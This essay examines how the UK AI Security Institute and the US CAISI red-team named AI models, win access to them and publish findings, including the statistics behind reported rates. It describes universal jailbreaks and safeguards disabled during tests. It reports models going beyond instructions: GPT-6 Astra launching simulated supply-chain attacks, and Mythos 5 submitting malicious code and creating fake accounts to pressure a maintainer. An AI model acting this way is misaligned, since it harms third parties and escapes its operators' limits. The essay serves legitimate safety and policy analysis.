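# Government publication of red-team findings about named AI models: how it is done and what follows politically

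## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they publish

Some governments run research bodies that attack AI models to find out how they fail, and these bodies sometimes publish the results and name the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, OpenAI's model sometimes went beyond its instructions and inserted malicious code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). Constantin (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that no real systems were involved.

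A named finding is a published test result that identifies the model, and therefore its developer. Governments have published named findings for about two years, and most have come from AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body licenses models, so companies don't need their approval before a release. A published finding has an effect only if the people who read it act on it, such as the developer's customers, its rivals, ministers and legislators.

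### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and safeguards

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with permission or in a test, to find how it fails. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that will discuss any detective novel but must not reveal who did it. The librarians would red-team it by trying to get it to name the murderer. If a direct question fails but a request for "the detective's letter home after the trial" works, they have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In the library, it would be a single paragraph that, pasted before a question about any novel in the catalogue, gets the chatbot to name the murderer.

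In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at AISI looks for such attacks, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that someone can follow to get harmful and accurate answers consistently. Testers take universal jailbreaks more seriously than narrow ones because the attacker doesn't have to start again for each new question, and anyone who obtains the text can reuse it.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. The library could train the chatbot itself to decline (a trained refusal), and it could add a classifier, a smaller model that reads the questions or answers and blocks any that would give away the ending. Developers use these safeguards together. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute and screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. When the probe flags an exchange,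 a more powerful classifier examines both sides of the conversation.

Testers can switch off some layers of protection, which changes what a result means. OpenAI reports its own jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's report on its own and outside tests of a model at release.) The jailbreak tests attack the main model without the classifiers that protect the public product, and OpenAI points out that they measure only one layer. AISI likewise turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers in the September simulations, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a later test in which a newer OpenAI model broke into AISI's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched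 off the cyber safeguards, no simulated security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

So official findings address at least three different questions: what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, whether it oversteps its instructions unprompted, and whether its safeguards hold. The two OpenAI results above concern the first two questions. They are not evidence that the public product's safeguards fail, because testers could show that only by attacking those safeguards while they were switched on.

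### AISI and CAISI

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the press sometimes calls it a watchdog. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has over 100 technical staff. In its May 2024 progress report, it reported having just over 30 researchers.

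CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its mandate is more openly about national competition than AISI's. In a September 2025 release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST describes CAISI as industry's main US government contact for testing and says its tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", foreign influence through them, and the state of international competition.

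In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its evaluations of named models predate the change, so readers will find them under the older names.

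The American body is small and unsettled. It is allocated $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One director served for days in April 2026 and the next for a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. In October, the Reuters article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential appointees there. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. By October, the center had stopped publishing its research on how safely particular systems performed. It still works on methods,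 and in November NIST issued the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car testing, in which the US highway safety agency crashes vehicles, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. AISI and CAISI do something like the testing and publishing, but they have no power to prescribe standards. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a voluntary collaboration. The American framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other parts of a government may have stronger powers and may use them because of a test result, as the US government did over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

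### How a finding becomes public, and who chooses the words

Davies says outsiders have trouble tracking jailbreaks because the information is scattered across system cards, academic reports and Twitter posts. Official findings are similarly scattered. They reach the public by at least six routes, and control over the wording varies by route.

A testing body has the most control when it publishes **its own report**. AISI writes its own blog posts and sometimes attaches a technical report, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. It has even named models when disclosing a mishap in its own testing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge on 28 July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions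 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. AISI could add its own caveats, and it asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

A testing body inside a ministry does not control everything published around its findings. NIST's release on the Chinese developer DeepSeek puts a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick above the detailed results. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's evaluators had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, a narrower basis than his remarks might suggest.

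**A passage in the developer's system card** leaves the wording to the company. According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI added that it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, and that AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The passage is frank and damaging to OpenAI, but the company also decides where such a passage appears and whether to revise it. Readers can see some revisions in OpenAI's log for the GPT-6 Astra card, which lists six changes in the first month, including corrected scores on a health benchmark and the removal of a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". None of the entries mentions an outside tester.

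Staff members choose the wording of **their own social-media posts**, within any limits their employer sets. A post can appear on launch day, well before a technical report. It has little room to describe the test's settings, and readers may not be able to tell whether it gives the institute's view or the author's.

**A joint assessment by two governments** requires two agencies to agree on one text. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. A joint finding is presumably harder to dismiss as one government's view, but each agency also gets a chance to remove sentences it dislikes.

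The testing body also writes **aggregate trends reports**, but these cover the industry as a whole. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. This format lets the institute report a worrying trend without basing it on one company's product, but readers cannot hold any one company accountable for the trend.

**A leak or press briefing** gives nobody full control over what the public learns. In June 2026 the public learned about the jailbreak behind the US government's action against Anthropic largely from unnamed sources. Willison (2026) quotes one report that relied on a source "familiar with the administration's thinking", and notes that Anthropic described the same attack as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Whether a jailbreak is universal is a technical question that a published test could help settle, but without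 one, readers have to choose between the company's description and an anonymous official's.

### From 2024 to late 2026

The dated list of publications that AISI keeps, together with NIST's releases, gives the outline:

- **May 2024.** AISI publishes its first technical results on leading models, covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards. It gives the models pseudonyms.
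- **November and December 2024.** The British and American institutes publish joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December), the first such reports to name the model.
- **September 2025.** CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek.
- **2026.** AISI names models often: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, Kimi K3 in July (with CAISI), Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its incident report, GPT-6 Astra in September and then GPT-6.2 Astra.

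AISI began routinely naming companies in the same year that CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations.

Of the 14 publications that Britain's AISI listed under the heading "Red Team" between February 2025 and November 2026, only one has a model's name in its title and only one more has models' names in its summary. The other twelve present methods, principles, or behaviour across several models. Many of the 2026 reports that name models concern what those models can do in cyber tasks. The repeated defeat of GPT-5.6's safeguards, probably a more awkward kind of result for a company, appeared in OpenAI's own system card.

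### What publication can change

Publication can affect whose claims about safety people believe. OpenAI's launch summary of 3 September 2026 described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. These statements can both be true, because the tests differed. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, while AISI looked only at simulated cyber exercises and had disabled the classifiers. Still, a customer who read only the launch summary would have had a more favourable view of Astra than one who also read AISI's report.

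Publishing findings can also affect relations with developers. AISI depends on access that companies can refuse, and a company that resents a report can offer less next time. Companies do have a reason to keep cooperating, because the testers find attacks for them to fix. Davies describes his team working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks, report them and repair the weaknesses. Third parties can also affect the relationship. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

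The third effect is political exposure. Legislators and rival companies can quote a named finding against the developer, and the government that published it is on record as having known about the problem. Publishing nothing also exposes a government to questions. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI, whose models CAISI had tested, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

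## Getting access to a model, and what can be asked in return

A government body needs access to a model before it can publish a finding about it. It can attack the public product, download the model if the developer has released the weights, or ask the developer for access that the public doesn't have. Both what the testers can find out and the developer's power to stop them depend on the route.

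### Routes to a testable model

Anyone with an account can attack a model through its public interface. Testers who do this face the same trained refusals and classifiers as a criminal, so a jailbreak that works is direct evidence that the public safeguards fail. The testers don't need the developer's consent to publish the jailbreak. However, the developer may forbid such attacks in its terms of service, and it can close the testers' accounts.

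Testers learn much less when a model refuses a request, because they can't tell whether it could have written working malicious code, for example. If they are testing the public product, the developer may change it after the test, and then nobody can reproduce the result. They also can't start until the public already has the model.

Testers have more freedom with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't watch them, alter the model or cut them off. They can also retrain it to remove its refusals, which shows what someone determined to misuse it could get out of it. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI could evaluate them without the Chinese company's agreement. Tests of a downloaded model don't show how well the developer's own hosted service, which may add classifiers, resists attack.

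Pre-release access is permission for an outside tester to use a model before the public can. The developer still has time to fix what the testers find, and ministers can hear about a dangerous capability before the model goes on sale. But the developer decides when the testers get the model, for how long and in which version, and that version may differ from the one it sells. A report published before the launch would reveal an unannounced product, so in practice the developer also influences how early the report can come out.

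Some tests, whether run before or after release, need a version of the model with safeguards switched off. If the model is closed, only the developer can supply this. AISI had such a version of GPT-6 Astra for its September simulations. Testers may also want to read the model's reasoning, but companies often show ordinary users only a summary of it.

Anthropic's autumn release shows how much the means of access affects what a government can test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to approved users. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. It could presumably still attack Fable 5.1 as any customer could and publish the attacks that worked, but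 it could not easily measure how well the underlying model hacks with fewer safeguards.

A public body therefore needs the developer's consent mainly to find out what closed models can do, and much less to show that a public product's safeguards fail.

### What each side gets from voluntary access

AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Companies have had reasons to cooperate. AISI's experts test their models for free, and developers would rather hear of vulnerabilities before launch than after. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens in its pre-deployment tests. A developer can also tell customers that a government has tested its model. This is more valuable to the developer if customers believe the government would have published a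 bad result, so demanding a veto over publication would make it less valuable.

Access gives the public body early warning. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, recalls that an earlier Claude Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone could use it against the financial system. If a government's staff have already tested such a model, they can brief ministers from their own results. Access also gives Britain some standing abroad. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents.

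The published agreements contain little about what a testing body may publish. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements giving the American institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The announcement describes joint research and feedback to the companies but doesn't reproduce the agreements. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025), which are not legally binding and deal largely with public services and economic growth. They don't settle whether a company may see a finding in advance, ask for cuts or object to the use of its name. Google DeepMind's expanded partnership with AISI, announced in December 2025, provides for joint reports, which give the company a say in the wording.

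In February 2024, AISI said its general approach would be to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and to publish selected results while restricting proprietary, sensitive or national security information. This policy lets the institute withhold a great deal for good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether a missing result was withheld to protect a trade secret, to protect the public or to avoid embarrassing someone.

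Developers like to cite outside tests on launch day, which gives a testing body something to bargain with. It could agree to be cited only if the developer accepts in advance that the body may publish its findings in its own words. It could also ask for a version of the model without safeguards, enough time to use it, and notice of any changes between the tested version and the released one. These terms are easier to get before a test than after one that has gone badly for the developer.

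### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In autumn 2026 the bargain broke down temporarily under pressure from a third party. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Jones reports that only American vetting organisations had received the model, and that the company had never bypassed the British institute before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had access, so the restriction covered foreign organisations in general. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

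The *Financial Times* broke the story, which caused alarm in Britain. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, adds that people in the UK feared that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not address Mythos 5.1 specifically. OpenAI was still sharing models with AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that same week.

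CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was already deciding which companies and other bodies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, explains that the two companies had previously chosen the members of their restricted programmes themselves but now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, writes that by 18 September British officials suspected that their access now depended on the US government too, and calls the arrangement a system of "patronage".

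On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

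A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said that asking for American review first was justified "because they're American companies", and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The reporting shows no link between the request and anything AISI had published.

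The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic withheld the next version of Mythos 5 in retaliation. Anthropic did so five weeks after AISI's July testing incident, in which Mythos 5 had behaved worst, but its restriction also excluded foreign organisations that had published nothing about its models. AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra can't have prompted the request either, because it came out four days after Politico's story.

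The official's claim of a uniform policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month. American testers may have finished with Astra by then, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. It is also unclear how far the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order prompted the restriction, but Politico described a request and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. Earlier reports about approved lists of users make government influence on the decision seem likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish who decided what.

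The White House had asked for a delay, but models were reaching the market quickly. Kelly notes that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's story. Once a model is on sale, a British tester can buy an account like anyone else, but a delay still denies the institute early access and any version without safeguards. A delay that lasts until launch is as bad as a refusal for a body that wants flaws fixed before then.

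AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute kept publishing, and released its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks while the White House request was still in effect.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to Butcher, the institute would again be able to test unreleased models from companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The British government confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK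 to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, at 40 days from its launch to the reported reversal. The reversal restored developers' permission to give Britain early access but does not require them to do so. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes them as free to give that access without falling foul of the administration.

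If the US government had gained a lasting monopoly on reviewing new American models before release, the public might have had no government findings about those models until after launch. CAISI no longer publishes assessments of particular systems, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Does dependence soften what AISI publishes?

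Someone who distrusts voluntary testing can argue that AISI's staff will leave out or tone down some findings because they know the institute's most valuable work depends on access that companies may refuse. Each critical finding that names a company would make a refusal more likely, because companies dislike such findings. The public would therefore see a less critical record than the one AISI keeps privately.

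The first premise is largely right. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's current operating model revolves around keeping its access to the most advanced models before deployment. They also think the institute has much to offer without that access, for instance by helping private testing firms become trusted providers. If every company withdrew access, AISI could still attack public products and open-weight models, but it would lose early findings, and most findings about the capabilities of closed models.

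There is less evidence for the second premise. OpenAI did not end AISI's access after the September report. The institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without the company's help. A single critical report evidently does not end a relationship, though companies could punish a tester in ways that outsiders wouldn't see, perhaps by allowing fewer days of testing or answering fewer questions.

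Nobody outside AISI can observe the third premise directly. If AISI holds back criticism to protect its access, it should hold back most when that access is in danger. Yet it published two critical pieces of work at such moments in the autumn of 2026. Its report on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September, during the hold. On 23 October, 12 days after news of the reversal, it published an investigation of Mythos 5, whose developer had just left AISI out of a major release.

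The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case from the July testing incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

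Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The comparison reads more naturally as a relevant result than as a favour to Anthropic, and their title still names the model. They also recommended that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation, which removes a convenient excuse for developers.

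This is still weaker evidence of independence than the Astra report. The incident happened in AISI's own test environment, so the institute had a reason to examine the model's share of the blame, even if that harmed relations with Anthropic. AISI did accept its own share, writing that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic had also analysed the incident itself, so AISI was not exposing something the company wanted to hide.

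These cases refute the strong version of the argument, that AISI can't risk criticising the companies it depends on. They don't refute the weaker version, that AISI leaves some findings out, because nobody can count the findings it chose not to publish. For example, the public learned from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.6's safeguards had been repeatedly defeated. There may be good reasons for this, such as the danger of helping attackers. But if dependence has softened what AISI publishes, findings about broken safeguards are the most likely to be affected.

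### Access by law

A legislature could give public testers a right of access to models, so that they don't have to rely on developers' goodwill. The European Union has done this for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model if the information it has obtained from the provider is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

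AISI has no comparable power, but the Commission's power has limits. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could demand access to a model that has not yet gone on sale, or one that the developer offers only to American organisations. Mythos 5.1 was at first not on sale, and was then offered only to American organisations. The power has also applied only since 2 August 2026, which leaves little time to have completed an evaluation and published its findings.

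A body with a legal right of access may get a model more easily but find it harder to publish what it learns, because the law also imposes confidentiality. Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. It doesn't expressly forbid the Commission from announcing that a named model failed a test. But a company could argue that details of the failure reveal how its safeguards work, and it could cite a statutory duty of confidentiality, which AISI's partners cannot.

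Illinois will instead require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first American state law to require such audits. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without red-teaming its models, and their conclusions would not carry a government's name as AISI's do.

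Britain may move closer to the European position. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach.

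A British statute would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but it would help less if the American government were the obstacle, as it was in September. Earlier in 2026 the US government had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. If it did the same while British law required access, a developer would have to break one country's rules, and a company based in the United States would probably break the British ones.

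## Producing a finding that can bear a developer's name

Once testers have access to a model, they need a result that will survive scrutiny by the company it names. The developer will look for mistakes, rivals may quote the finding to customers, and journalists will shorten it to a headline and a percentage. The testing body can't prevent this, but it can make sure anyone who checks the report can find out what the testers did and to which model.

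### What a finding has to state

Suppose the librarians with the detective-novel chatbot announce that it gives away endings. The supplier would reasonably ask which version they tested and whether the spoiler classifier was on. It would also ask whether a schoolchild got the murderer's name in ten seconds or a professional needed a week, and whether this happened once in three attempts or once in three thousand. Someone must also have decided whether a hint about the murderer counts as a spoiler. Other libraries' chatbots might be no better.

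A government report that names a company should state the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how skilled the attackers were and how much time they had, how many attempts they made, what counted as success, and which models were used for comparison.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is about 14% in 15 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁵) and about 63% in 100. A developer who says its model blocked 99% of attempts and a tester who says a patient attacker usually gets through could therefore both be right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports a test by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, of attacks hidden in outside content such as web pages. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

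Testers also need to define success carefully. A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong answer, or one that a beginner couldn't use. For this reason, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk. Testers who count every compliant answer as a success should say so.

### The GPT-6 Astra evaluation

AISI's September report meets most of these requirements. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers placed models in simulated hacking competitions with a specified target. Earlier attempts on the target had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers measured whether the model would attack outsiders, such as open-source maintainers, to win.

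Most runs began partway through a long task, so the researchers could reproduce its late, frustrated stage without running all of it. The model received a compaction message, a summary of earlier work that lets an agent continue a task too long for it to read in full. Other language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people the tested model dealt with.

| What a reader needs to know | What AISI's report on Astra provides |
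|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra with its full reasoning visible, generally at the highest reasoning setting; no version number in the main text |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| Pressure on the model | No human attacker; a very hard task, earlier failures and a limit of 200 turns |
| Attempts | 100 scenarios, with five runs of each |
| Test for success | Language models graded the runs, and people checked the grading |
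| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios |

Astra completed an attack in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. An attack counted as complete if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. Souly and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because some runs reached the turn limit while the model was still at an earlier stage of the attack.

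The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Operators could therefore prevent most of this behaviour by writing clearer instructions, although Astra still broke an explicit rule in four runs.

OpenAI could defend Astra on some of the details. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, whereas the two older models never asked. The only reply available was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A developer might argue that the message more or less gave permission. AISI answers that such messages are standard when agents work alone, and that Astra sometimes proceeded after noting that no human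 had written the message. I wouldn't count asking against Astra, but asking achieves little if the model then accepts a reply it knows is automatic.

The comparison in the September report covers only OpenAI's models, so it supports the claim that Astra did worse than its predecessors but can't show that OpenAI did worse than its rivals. In the later investigation of Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues partly filled this gap by running a similar evaluation on eight recent models, including some of Anthropic's.

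### Checking a published number

OpenAI's system card, in a summary of AISI's findings, gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%), than the 29% in the main text of AISI's later report. Souly and colleagues explain that the system card used an earlier version of the test, with less realistic simulations.

Sixty divided by 499 is 12.0%. Another 499 runs would probably give a slightly different number, so a careful report adds a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. With p = 0.120, n = 499 and z = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the limits:

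(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 9.5% to 15.2%, provided that the runs were independent.

The 499 runs probably weren't independent. AISI's published version used 100 scenarios with five runs of each, and the total of 499 suggests that the earlier version had the same plan and lost one run. A scenario that tempts a model once is likely to tempt it again, so five runs of one scenario provide less information than single runs of five scenarios. The results fit this pattern, since Astra completed attacks in 52% of runs on the ten scenarios chosen for tempting it, compared with 29% overall.

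Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, the 499 runs would carry about as much information as 166 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 8% to 18%. If repeated runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the equivalent number would be about 100, and the interval would be about 7% to 20%. If AISI published the results for each scenario, readers could estimate ρ and calculate the interval.

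Even the widest of these intervals excludes 29%. An interval covers only the chance variation from repeating the same test, and AISI had changed the test by making the simulations more realistic and giving the simulating model more chances to correct its mistakes. The two documents may also have counted slightly different behaviour, since the system card defines its 60 cases less precisely. Differences of this kind evidently affected the result more than chance did.

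Neither percentage is therefore a fixed property of Astra, and comparisons between models make sense only within one version of the test. Astra's 29% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 6% come from the same version, and the gap between them is too large to attribute to chance, even if each scenario is counted only once.

### What a customer can't learn from the 29%

The figure does not estimate how often the public version of Astra attacks other people's software, because AISI's test did not measure the effect of two of that version's protections. AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers, which Souly and colleagues think would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also monitors the public product for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools.

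AISI also designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour it was looking for, and few customers ask a model to win a nearly impossible hacking competition. Rates were far lower in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, where Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 (0.135%). These rates probably reflect routine programming better than AISI's results do, though OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from outside use. They are a poor guide to what Astra does when it is stuck on a hacking task.

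OpenAI accepts the reason for testing without classifiers, and says UK AISI disabled them in an earlier cyber test "to measure underlying capability". AISI's *Incident Report* calls the institute's own test conditions "deliberately permissive".

People may repeat the number without the condition. Constantin mentioned the disabled classifiers directly below the headline, but someone who read only the headline would have learned that the attacks were simulated, not that the classifiers were disabled. UK AISI now states the condition early. In the introduction to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which is about its hardest simulated network, it warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". A testing body could go further and put the state of the safeguards in the same sentence as the number, because people will copy that sentence.

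### Effort as a measure of safeguards

A success rate is less informative about whether safeguards hold, because a skilled attacker changes tactics after each failure. AISI therefore also measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and over 7 hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long. The first jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the second had to be newly developed.

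AISI also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some safeguards still improved, and a safeguard that takes longer to break gives more protection even if it can eventually be broken.

The extra hours hinder some attackers more than others. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, so many amateurs may give up, but a hostile intelligence service can easily spare seven hours. A longer attack also gives the developer more time to notice it and ban the account.

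The 40-fold figure applies to two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. AISI found much less progress for some other systems and for requests outside biology. Open-weight models were particularly easy to attack. More capable models weren't reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

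AISI didn't name the two systems, and the comparison would need more support before it could be published with their names. The attack that took 10 minutes relied on a weakness somebody had already published, and the same system might have lasted for hours before that weakness was published. Experts also differ in skill, and one who has just broken a similar system starts with an advantage. A report that names the systems should therefore state how many people attacked each one, what they knew beforehand and when they stopped.

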